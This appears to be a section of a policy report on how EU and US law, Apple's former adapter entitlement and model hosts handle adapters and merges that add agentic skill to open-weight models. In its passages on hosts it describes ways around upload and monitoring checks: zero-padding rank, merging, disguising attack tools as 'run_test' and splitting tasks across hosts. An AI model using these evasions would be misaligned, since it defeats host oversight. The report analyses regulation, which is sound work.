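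A developer can help a regulator only in ways its terms allow. Neither the Llama 4 agreement nor the Gemma terms require a maker to test an adapter before publishing it, or to report that it makes the model a better agent. Both restrict harmful uses, but an adapter trained on harmless recordings does not necessarily breach those restrictions, even if it weakens the model's refusals. Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to rely on such terms. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they want legislatures to decide which uses to restrict by statute.

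## The European Union's one-third compute rule and other laws on modified models

A law can bind people who never accepted a model's licence, including someone who publishes an adapter, but most laws on advanced AI put their duties on the companies that train large models. Under the European Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on duties too if the change took more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. Training an adapter that adds agentic skill to a small model can take less than a thousandth of that amount, and a merge takes no training.

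### Who counts as a provider

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

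$$C \approx 6PD$$

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights and about 15 trillion pre-training tokens, this gives $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Meta is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model.

A provider must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

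These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has mostly held technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

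The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The amendments also did not change the Act's definitions of a provider and a general-purpose model. The one-third figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could revise it without new legislation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

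### The one-third test

The AI Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, without giving a test for when this makes them a provider. The Commission answers that it happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

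$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for that model's class. That is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

These substitutes are usually stricter than thresholds based on the original model's actual training compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate above gives a threshold of $2.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about seven times the substitute. A modifier who can estimate the original compute can therefore usually use more compute before reaching the threshold than one who cannot.

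Someone who exceeds the one-third compute threshold must document only their modification and the data they used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of testing and reporting duties.

Supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only if the supply is part of a commercial activity, although the model can be free of charge. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter might fall outside the Act for that reason alone. When a developer uploads a model to an online library, the Commission treats the developer, not the library, as the provider.

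The Commission applies no such threshold to the original provider's own changes. It treats everything the provider does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must keep its documentation up to date. If Meta trained an agent adapter for Llama, its existing duties would extend to the result, while an outside developer who trained an identical adapter would have no duties as a provider.

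### What an agent adapter uses

Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning run on MATH problems makes a good test case. The model wrote 320,000 answers. Suppose that each had 1,000 tokens and that training used each answer once. The tokens then number $3.2\times10^{8}$, and the training compute is

$$C \approx 6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(3.2\times10^{8})\approx 1.5\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The threshold of $2.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP is about 16,000 times higher. This calculation leaves out the compute used to write the answers, which would add about a third, and the saving from training a small adapter instead of every weight, which is about a third at rank 1. Both corrections are small compared with the gap.

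The number of weights cancels when both sides use the same formula, because modifying a model and pre-training it involve the same P. The test then becomes

$$D_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,D_{\text{original}}$$

Someone modifying Llama-3.1-8B would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, to reach the one-third threshold. The model's size does not affect this token count.

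The Commission also accepts hardware-based estimates, which multiply the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Samsung phone assistant's adapter took about four and a half hours to train on one graphics processor. Assuming a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which is close to the Commission's assumptions for a recent processor, that comes to about $8\times10^{18}$ FLOP.

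Even a much larger run stays below the threshold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning. If each had 10,000 tokens, the total would be 53 billion tokens, compared with about 14.8 trillion for pre-training the underlying model. By token count, an outsider who repeated the reinforcement learning would reach about a ninetieth of the threshold.

| Modification | Estimated compute, FLOP | Threshold, FLOP | How far below |
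|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B | $1.5\times10^{19}$ | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | 16,000 times |
| The same run, original compute unknown | $1.5\times10^{19}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 2,200 times |
| Phone assistant's adapter, original compute unknown | $8\times10^{18}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 4,000 times |
| Repeat of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | 90 times |

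### How to count a merge

Because a merge updates no weights by training, the plain reading of the one-third test gives it a training compute of zero.

When someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the European Commission counts the compute that trained the combined weights toward the new model's cumulative total. This matters most for the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If a company merged two separately pre-trained models that took $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP each, the total would be $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP and the presumption would apply to the merged model, although it applied to neither parent.

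Under the same rule, the one-third test would make almost anyone who merges models a provider. The coding, tool-use and memory agents that Yuan and colleagues merged all started from one Qwen model, so counting each parent's full history would count the same pre-training three times. Counting the shared pre-training once leaves only the agents' own fine-tuning, which is probably far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't cover shared ancestors, but counting once fits the Commission's aim better, because repeated copies of one pre-training run add no capability.

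The European Commission could still decide that a merge or a small adapter made someone a provider, since the one-third figure only indicates a significant change. The merged model of Yuan and colleagues called tools far better than its coding parent, which looks like a significant change in capability. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the compute test as the specific condition. A modifier who relied on the FAQ would have strong grounds for complaint if the Commission fined them.

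### Why the Commission measures compute

Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the criterion for a general-purpose model fairly straightforward. A capability test would be much harder to apply, because individual developers would have to choose the tasks, run the test and decide how large a gain is significant.

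The Commission made the test relative to treat models of different sizes equally. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which justifies asking for a copyright policy and a summary of that data. For models with systemic risk, it reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such a large modification.

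The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. It calls the threshold primarily forward-looking, since people may use more compute for modifications in future. The FAQ presents the high threshold as an advantage because most people who fine-tune a model avoid new paperwork.

The main objection to the compute rule is that the type of change can matter more than the compute it takes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme by Hacker and Holweg that sorts modifications by kind instead. It treats giving a model documents to consult, writing its system prompt and making minor fine-tuning adjustments as insubstantial. Substantial modifications include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and breaking a model's safeguards. Removing a model's refusals would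 therefore count as substantial, however little compute it took.

But sorting modifications by kind also creates borderline cases. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers is not on the list, although it closely resembles the listed methods. The scheme would also count a harmless change of tone as substantial if it was made by reinforcement learning, but not a powerful new harness that altered only the prompt. Agent training on harmless recordings could count as substantial or not, depending on what qualifies as a minor adjustment.

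Another complaint concerns predictability. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), describes the one-third figure as a general presumption, with the degree of change still judged case by case. A stricter reading of "significant change" would help cover agent adapters trained with little compute, but it would leave thousands of small developers unsure of their duties. The Commission chose to give those developers certainty and accepted that its rule would miss some important modifications.

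### American laws on later modification

American laws use compute mainly to identify the developers of the largest models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

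California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model and explicitly counts the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

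These provisions apply to the developer's own changes. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, someone who adds a small adapter to another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer. The original developer does not have to report on the modified version either. The law does not cover Llama-3.1-8B, because its training compute was about 1/140 of the threshold.

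New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. A compute threshold alone would not cover the distilled models, because distillation does not repeat the original training. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. An agent adapter that costs a few dollars would not have met even the original distillation test.

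California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train, along with their "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies that others had fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute, and copies combined with other software. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

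The bill counted giving a model access to tools and removing its safeguards as post-training modifications, so a developer would have had to consider adapters, merges and harnesses made by other people. Responsibility would have passed to the person who fine-tuned the model only if they used at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute limit is 30% of the $10^{26}$ threshold, close to the EU's one third, but the original developer would have remained responsible for smaller changes.

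| Law | When an outside modifier takes on the developer's duties | Who answers for smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Normally above a third of the original compute | No new provider; the original provider keeps its duties for its own model |
| California SB 53 | On the natural reading, only if their own compute exceeds $10^{26}$ operations | No specific duty for strangers' changes |
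| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | At $3\times10^{25}$ operations and more than $10 million | Original developer, with reasonable care |

Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The evidence on adapters partly supports that objection. But the bill's rules for derivatives were separate from its size threshold, and lawmakers could apply the same approach to smaller models or define the models it covers by capability.

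### Uses, purposes, hosts and users

Article 25 of the AI Act also covers people who change an AI system, regardless of how much compute they use. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act lists choosing job applicants as a high-risk use, so a company that added an adapter to a general assistant and sold the result as a recruitment agent would probably take on those duties, however small the adapter was.

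Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider stops being the provider of the changed system but must help the new provider with documentation, information about known failures and technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, warns that rules on substantial modification could draw companies outside high-risk areas into helping others comply.

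The same regulation also bans some AI systems because of their purpose, including systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems for making child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act's prohibitions at €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

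A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such images, which includes getting around the safeguards of a lawful system.

Adapters make these provisions harder to apply. An adapter that adds nudity to photographs has an obvious purpose, but the ban covers AI systems, and an adapter generates nothing without a base model. A court might treat the adapter's publisher as supplying the essential part of a banned system. The court would also have to decide whether loading such an adapter is a "significant technical modification" of the base model. Training an adapter takes some skill, but loading a finished one takes seconds. If loading counts as a minor step, the base model's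 provider may have to guard against it.

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse images. Its definition of an image generator includes information in electronic form, so an adapter file would fit it even without a base model.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's files is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it knows, and it must give people a way to report such content. It does not have to search every upload. Regulators can therefore have a file removed if another law makes it illegal, but no law generally makes an agent adapter illegal.

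Computer-crime laws apply to the person who uses the agent. Someone who directs an agent to break into a computer can commit the same offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as someone who does it by hand. The AI Act's duties on deployers do not cover personal, non-professional use, so a person who runs an agent at home for such use is mainly subject to ordinary criminal and civil law.

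### A rule that permits only tool-like AI

Existing laws try to reduce particular harms, and none bans an AI system simply for being autonomous. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a rule closer to such a ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He would enforce the rule with limits on computing power, strict liability for systems that combine all three, and safety requirements that rise with the risk.

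Adapters make this idea hard to apply to released weights. Pre-training supplies most of a model's generality and intelligence, and agent training can then add autonomy with little compute. An adapter could therefore turn a model that a regulator had certified as a tool into an agent. Aguirre's proposed limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP on training would not prevent this, because the adapter adds almost nothing to the total.

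| Where the rule attaches | Existing law | Gap under a tool-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base model at release | AI Act duties on providers, SB 53 | Someone adds autonomy after the assessment |
| Person who modifies the model | One-third test, Article 25 | The compute test misses adapters and merges; Article 25 covers only listed uses |
| File, by its purpose | EU ban on intimate imagery | The same tool-use adapter can serve harmless and harmful ends |
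| Host | Digital Services Act | The file is legal, and its maker can move it elsewhere |
| User | Computer-crime laws | Running an autonomous agent is not itself an offence |

A legislature could fill some of these gaps by basing modifiers' responsibilities on the resulting system instead of the compute they used. For example, it could require anyone who turns a certified tool into an agent to register or test the new system. This rule would cover merges and match Aguirre's aim better than the one-third test. But modifiers might not know they had created an agent. Training on a hundred recordings of work in a mathematical proof language restored general tool use in one model, and a merge can produce a skill that neither parent's developer intended for the combined system.

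Rules based on purpose work better for intimate images than for agents because the banned output is easy to describe. An adapter that improves tool use might help a model book travel, repair software or attack a server, depending on the instructions and the harness. A law could ban adapters advertised for attacks, but their makers could change the description without changing the file. A ban on all adapters for autonomous work would be clearer, but it would also cover ordinary office automation.

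Of the five, only the user assembles the complete agent, with its weights, harness and permissions, so regulators could measure autonomy most accurately at this stage. But a rule for users would be the hardest to enforce against individuals, because a model with 8 billion weights can run on a home computer. Regulators could more easily inspect businesses that sell agents or use them on a large scale.

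### The case for duties on the base developer

Duties on base developers are still needed despite these difficulties. There are few base developers, so they are much easier to supervise than thousands of modifiers, many of them anonymous. They can also afford more testing than almost anyone who fine-tunes their models, and they decide whether to publish the weights, which nobody can effectively recall once people have downloaded them.

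Experiments on adapters suggest that what an adapter can add depends partly on what the base model learned in pre-training. A developer can therefore learn something about agents later built from its model by testing the base model with several attempts at each task, a good harness and some agent training. Testing only the chatbot it plans to release would reveal much less.

The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of models with systemic risk to test them about as hard as realistic misusers could. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists stronger options, such as requiring developers to monitor modifications and withdraw access from people who misuse the model. These options suit models that customers use through a company's servers, but a developer cannot withdraw weights that someone has downloaded. The paper also describes a "buffer", a safety margin that allows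 for later modifications. The developer would specify the point at which a modification is likely to exceed it.

A buffer could work for released weights, but it could not rely on compute alone, because a 75-second merge could add tool use while ten hours of training on harmless data might change little. A developer would have to express the buffer as a change in measured skill, after trying the low-compute methods that outsiders are likely to use. The buffer would also become out of date as people found better methods and published stronger agents to merge.

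Opponents of this approach fairly object that a developer cannot test every combination. Automatic liability for a stranger's adapter might also lead companies to stop publishing weights, which benefit researchers and small businesses. The EU's imagery rules offer a compromise by requiring corrective measures only if they are reasonable for the particular system, including the way its provider released it. SB 1047 similarly demanded reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

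Reasonable care could also include checking how a new release affects older models. Lin and colleagues found that a weight difference can carry mathematical skill back to an older release. If the same is true of agentic skill, a company that publishes a stronger agent also makes it possible to add that skill to its older models. Before publishing the new weights, the company could add the difference to its older models and test the results.

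## Apple's adapter entitlement and the companies that run uploaded adapters

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little control over which adapters other people load. A company that runs the model itself has much more control, because every adapter has to pass through its software. Apple built the strictest such system for the language model on its phones and computers. Outside developers could train adapters for the model but needed Apple's permission to ship them to customers. Apple stopped supporting adapters in 2026. Companies that run open-weight models for customers still accept adapters trained elsewhere, and the checks they describe in public mostly test whether a file will load.

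### How Apple controlled adapters

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model for Apple's devices, a larger one for its servers, and a software framework that lets apps use them. The framework offered LoRA adapters and tool calling, and constrained each call to a valid format. The device model has about 3 billion weights, as does the base model of Samsung's phone assistant.

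To train an adapter, a developer had to join Apple's developer programme and use a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The second test version of the toolkit added tool calls to the training-example format, so developers could train adapters for tool use. A finished adapter takes up about 160 MB, which is about 80 million parameters at 16 bits per weight. Each Samsung adapter has half as many again. The Samsung adapters changed how an agent behaved, so Apple's were probably large enough to do the same.

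Members could train and test adapters on their own machines without asking Apple. To put one in an app for customers, they had to request an entitlement, which is Apple's permission to use a restricted feature. They then stored the adapter on a server, and each customer's device downloaded the version that matched its system. When the app loaded the file, the system compared the file's signature with the installed model's and rejected the adapter if the two differed.

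Apple uses its developer agreement to limit adapters' purposes, because a signature cannot show what an adapter is for. The agreement defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose Apple's acceptable-use rules permit, and it requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" in support of those rules. Files that an app downloads after installation must meet the same agreement, including the App Store's review guidelines, so a developer who passed review with a harmless adapter would break the contract by swapping in a harmful one.

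Developers were largely responsible for checking how their adapters behaved. Apple told them to design their own evaluation for each adapter and to include safety in it. Apple's published steps for deploying an adapter do not include a test by the company, although its reviewers may have looked at some adapters when they examined the apps.

Apple's control was strong because it owned the model, the device and the official route for loading an adapter. It could refuse the entitlement, reject the app, or change the model so that old adapters no longer loaded. Someone who makes an adapter for Llama faces none of these obstacles, because users can get the base model from another website and run it with other software on other hardware. Apple's system still had gaps, since the toolkit included the model's files, which let a developer run any adapter privately, and developers can distribute Mac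 apps outside the App Store.

Each adapter was tied to one model version, so developers had to train a new one for each version of the toolkit. Old adapters eventually stopped working, and any approval would have lapsed with them, which a regulator might like. An earlier version of the developer agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model. Adapters for open-weight models don't expire this way, since a copy of Llama-3.1-8B from 2024 will accept the same adapters for as long as someone keeps it.

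### Why the entitlement no longer matters much

By June 2026, a developer had asked on Apple's forum for a toolkit that would work with the next generation of operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, someone evidently on Apple's staff replied that Apple would no longer support adapters as of version 27. Apple's download page now confirms that version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and does not work with the new systems.

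The reply gave no reason, but adapters had always been awkward for app makers. Crosley, who writes a blog for developers, quotes Apple's advice that adapters take up too much storage for most apps. Apple also recommended trying better prompts or tool calling first. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the version of the model that came with iOS 26.4 was also better at following instructions and calling tools, which left less for an adapter to add.

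In the same month, Apple began letting apps use the framework with any language model, on the device or on a server. It links to open-source packages that connect other on-device models to the framework. A developer could therefore merge an agent adapter into an open-weight model and put the merged checkpoint in an app. This would need more storage, since a model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, about nine times as much as one of Apple's adapters.

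Apple still decides which apps enter its store, and its acceptable-use rules still apply to its own models. But the adapter entitlement applied only to developers who changed the system model, and there is no equivalent for developers who bring a different model. A rule that copied Apple's old system would have to apply to the whole app, because an app maker can now avoid the system model.

### How one server runs many adapters

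Companies that run open-weight models have a commercial reason to accept adapters, because one copy of a base model in memory can serve many customers who each want a slightly different version.

A server works on many requests at once, in a batch. For request i, with input x and that customer's adapter matrices A and B, each adapted layer computes

$$y_i = Wx_i + \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}B_i(A_ix_i)$$

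The first term uses the same W for everyone, so the processor can compute it for the whole batch together. The second term differs by customer. Suppose two customers send the input (1, 1, 0) to the 3 × 3 matrix from the start of this report. The shared term is (1, 3, 3) for both. The first customer's adapter, also from that example, adds (1, 0, 2), which gives (2, 3, 5). If the second customer's adapter adds (0, 2, 0), the result is (1, 5, 3). The server computes both results without changing W.

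A rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million parameters and takes up 175 MB, so adapters for 100 customers, one each, would take up about 17.5 GB. Rank 32 is the default in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*.

| Arrangement | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| One base model and 100 separate adapters | 16 GB + 17.5 GB = 33.5 GB |
| 100 merged checkpoints | 1,600 GB |

The first arrangement fits on one 80 GB graphics processor and leaves more than half of the memory for handling requests. The second needs at least 20 such processors. *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide from KServe, an open-source system for running models, gives similar proportions, with 50 to 500 MB for a typical adapter and 10 to 100 GB for a full model.

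A host can offer thousands of adapters on a few machines because it can load them quickly when needed instead of keeping them all in memory. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, loads adapters when requests arrive and keeps recently used ones ready. A drive that reads 3 GB a second can fetch a 175 MB adapter in about 0.06 seconds.

Keeping an adapter separate from the base model adds a little computation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter adds 262,144 multiplications to the base model's 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. The delay that customers notice is larger. Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* says the first token often takes 10% to 30% longer to arrive, and that fewer requests are handled overall under heavy load. The company therefore recommends merging for a customer with only one adapter. Fireworks merges the adapter when the customer starts the deployment,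 so the customer still uploads only a small file.

### Which adapters the hosts accept

Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* lets customers upload adapters they trained elsewhere. An uploaded adapter must have a rank between 4 and 64, change only layers on an approved list, and name a base model that the company supports. The adapter runs on hardware reserved for that customer. Together AI imports adapters from Hugging Face or a storage archive, whether or not the customer trained them on its service. Cloudflare accepts uploads to Workers AI and says any adapter within its technical limits should generally work.

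| Service | What a customer can bring | Main conditions in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | An adapter from anywhere, or a complete model | Supported base model or architecture, rank 4 to 64 for adapters |
| Together AI | An adapter from anywhere, or a complete fine-tuned model | Supported base model, two required files for adapters |
| Cloudflare Workers AI | An adapter from anywhere | Technical limits on the adapter |
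| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Training data or a reward; Tinker trains the adapter | A base model that Tinker offers |

These limits come from the software that applies the adapters, and they would do little to stop an unwanted one. For example, Fireworks AI's minimum rank excludes the rank-1 adapters that matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments. Their makers can get around this without training by adding three columns of zeros to B and three rows of zeros to A, which makes the file rank 4 and leaves the product BA unchanged, and then adjusting the scaling constant. Someone whose adapter is too large can merge it into the base model and upload the complete model.

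When Amazon opened its Bedrock service to imports in 2024, it accepted complete models that used one of a few supported architectures. An adapter's maker could import it by first merging it into its base model. Together AI used to accept arbitrary models, but its newer system takes only fine-tuned versions of architectures it already runs. These architecture limits don't exclude agents, since an agent normally has the same architecture as its base model.

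### What hosts forbid and what they check

Hosts' terms usually forbid more than their upload systems check for. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, an automated summary of companies' terms, records a clause on prohibited content in Fireworks AI's terms and reports similar clauses on 286 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Such clauses let a host close an account after a complaint but don't require it to look for violations beforehand.

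The checks that Fireworks AI describes test whether a model will run. Its system looks for the required files, confirms the format and, for models that read images, runs one sample picture at startup. A model that passes gets the status "ready". These checks do not test refusals, hidden triggers or skill with tools. A host may run further unpublished checks, and would have some reason to keep the details of an abuse detector private.

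Identity checks at upload are also light. Fireworks AI customers need an account and an access key, and paying customers normally leave a billing record. Thinking Machines vetted people who asked for access when it launched Tinker in October 2025, then ended the waiting list two months later. Billing records and approved applications don't show what an adapter does, but they make it easier to find the person responsible later.

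Microsoft has gone further with models whose weights it does not release. By 2025, its Azure service screened the data that customers submitted to fine-tune some OpenAI models, then tested the resulting model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. Because customers never received the weights, they could not move a model that failed to another host. Azure's test could still miss some unsafe agents. Yang and colleagues found that search agents could look as safe as before on plain harmful requests yet send harmful queries once they had a search tool.

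A host testing an adapter must also confirm that the adapter has loaded. Fireworks AI warns that if it has not validated a server configuration for the exact version of a base model, its system can silently use a default configuration, and the deployment may then reject the adapter or respond like the base model. An assessor could run hundreds of tasks on such a deployment and approve an adapter that never loaded. Comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the adapter on a few prompts would catch this mistake.

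### What a host can and cannot see

Hosts see far more than the developer of an open-weight model does. They have the adapter file and the name of its base model, which customers have good reason to give correctly because most adapters work badly on any other model. On a shared server, customers must specify an adapter in each request, so the host can count how often each one is used. The prompts and answers also pass through the host's machines.

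For an agent, those prompts normally include the list of tools and the result of each call. A host could therefore see that an agent has a tool for sending email, that the model called it, and what the mail server returned.

The tools normally run on the customer's side, so the host cannot confirm that the message went out or that the tool did what its description claimed. A customer could name an attack program "run_test" and number its targets, so that the host would see only a request to run test 17. Customers can also split one task between several hosts, each of which would see only a few harmless-looking steps.

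A host also can't see how an adapter is used after it leaves the service. Fireworks AI lets customers download the adapters they train there and explains how to merge one with its base model locally. A customer who dislikes a host's rules can therefore take the trained adapter elsewhere.

### The Civitai removals

Civitai, a large website for sharing image-generation models, has already tried to remove a whole class of LoRA adapters, those that teach a generator one person's face. Many of the models on the site are adapters of this kind. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them hosted on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. About 96% of the models depicted women, and making a model took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

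Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. By July, people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. This was possible because anyone who had downloaded a model still had a complete copy. The ban probably did make the models harder to find, which matters when most users want a ready-made model.

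Civitai had an easier job finding models of real people than a host would have finding dangerous agent adapters. Such a model often carries the person's name, and a moderator can generate a few pictures to see whom it depicts. An agent adapter might have a vague name, its skill appears only over many steps, and there is no single banned output for a moderator to look for.

Hosts could reduce re-uploading by sharing a list of the strengths and directions that Han and colleagues computed from BA for each removed adapter. These do not depend on how a file stores A and B, so the list would catch disguised copies of a known adapter, whereas an uploader could defeat a list of file hashes by changing one number. Someone could still train a new adapter with the same skill, and a small amount of further training might change an old one enough to escape detection.

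### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Several proposals would give similar duties to companies that rent out computing power. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

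Checks that apply only to frontier-scale training runs would miss people who train adapters. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP is almost 7 million times the compute estimated in the previous section for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B. The Commerce Department's proposed identity check did not depend on the size of the training run, but it covered only foreign customers.

A check based on use would fit agents better. A host could ask for proof of identity when a customer deploys their own adapter, or when an agent's usage passes a certain volume. This would also make it harder for banned customers to open new accounts. Criminals could still use stolen identities or buy access through a reseller, and honest customers would have to hand over documents to run a small adapter.

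### Arguments over duties on hosts

The case for such duties is strongest for large models, because few people can run them at home. The table compares the memory needed for the weights alone with that of a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

| Base model | At 16 bits per weight | At 4 bits per weight | Fits on a 24 GB card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | At 4 bits |
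| Muse Spark, 816 billion weights | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | No |

Anyone running an agent based on Muse Spark needs a very expensive server or a company that rents one out. A regulator could supervise those companies much more easily than individual users, and they can stop serving an adapter immediately.

But most of the agents in the experiments above used models with 35 billion weights or fewer, which fit on one consumer graphics card, so their users would not need a host. Free software can do the same work as a commercial host. NVIDIA's Dynamo, for example, can load adapters from a local disk. Duties on hosts would therefore have the least effect on the small models for which adapters made the largest difference.

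Customers who prefer a large model could move to a host in another country. How many would move depends on price, speed and whether other governments adopt similar rules. A company that handles medical records or government contracts may have to keep its data in its own country, so it could not move easily, but someone planning a crime does not have that constraint.

Privacy is a more serious objection to monitoring than to testing. A hospital or law firm may use a dedicated deployment because it doesn't want a supplier reading its prompts, and some hosts promise not to keep them. Continuous scanning of tool calls would weaken that promise for every customer in order to catch a few. Running an adapter on the host's own test tasks before deployment exposes no customer conversations, though it may reveal something about the customer's business.

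The computing needed to test an adapter can cost little, at least for small models. If a host gives an adapter 200 tasks, each with 20 model calls that each read 4,000 tokens, the test reads 16 million tokens and costs $3.20 at an assumed price of $0.20 per million. Testing 100,000 adapters at that rate would cost $320,000. Building realistic test environments and having people examine the failures would probably cost more than the computing, and a small host would have fewer customers to spread those costs across.

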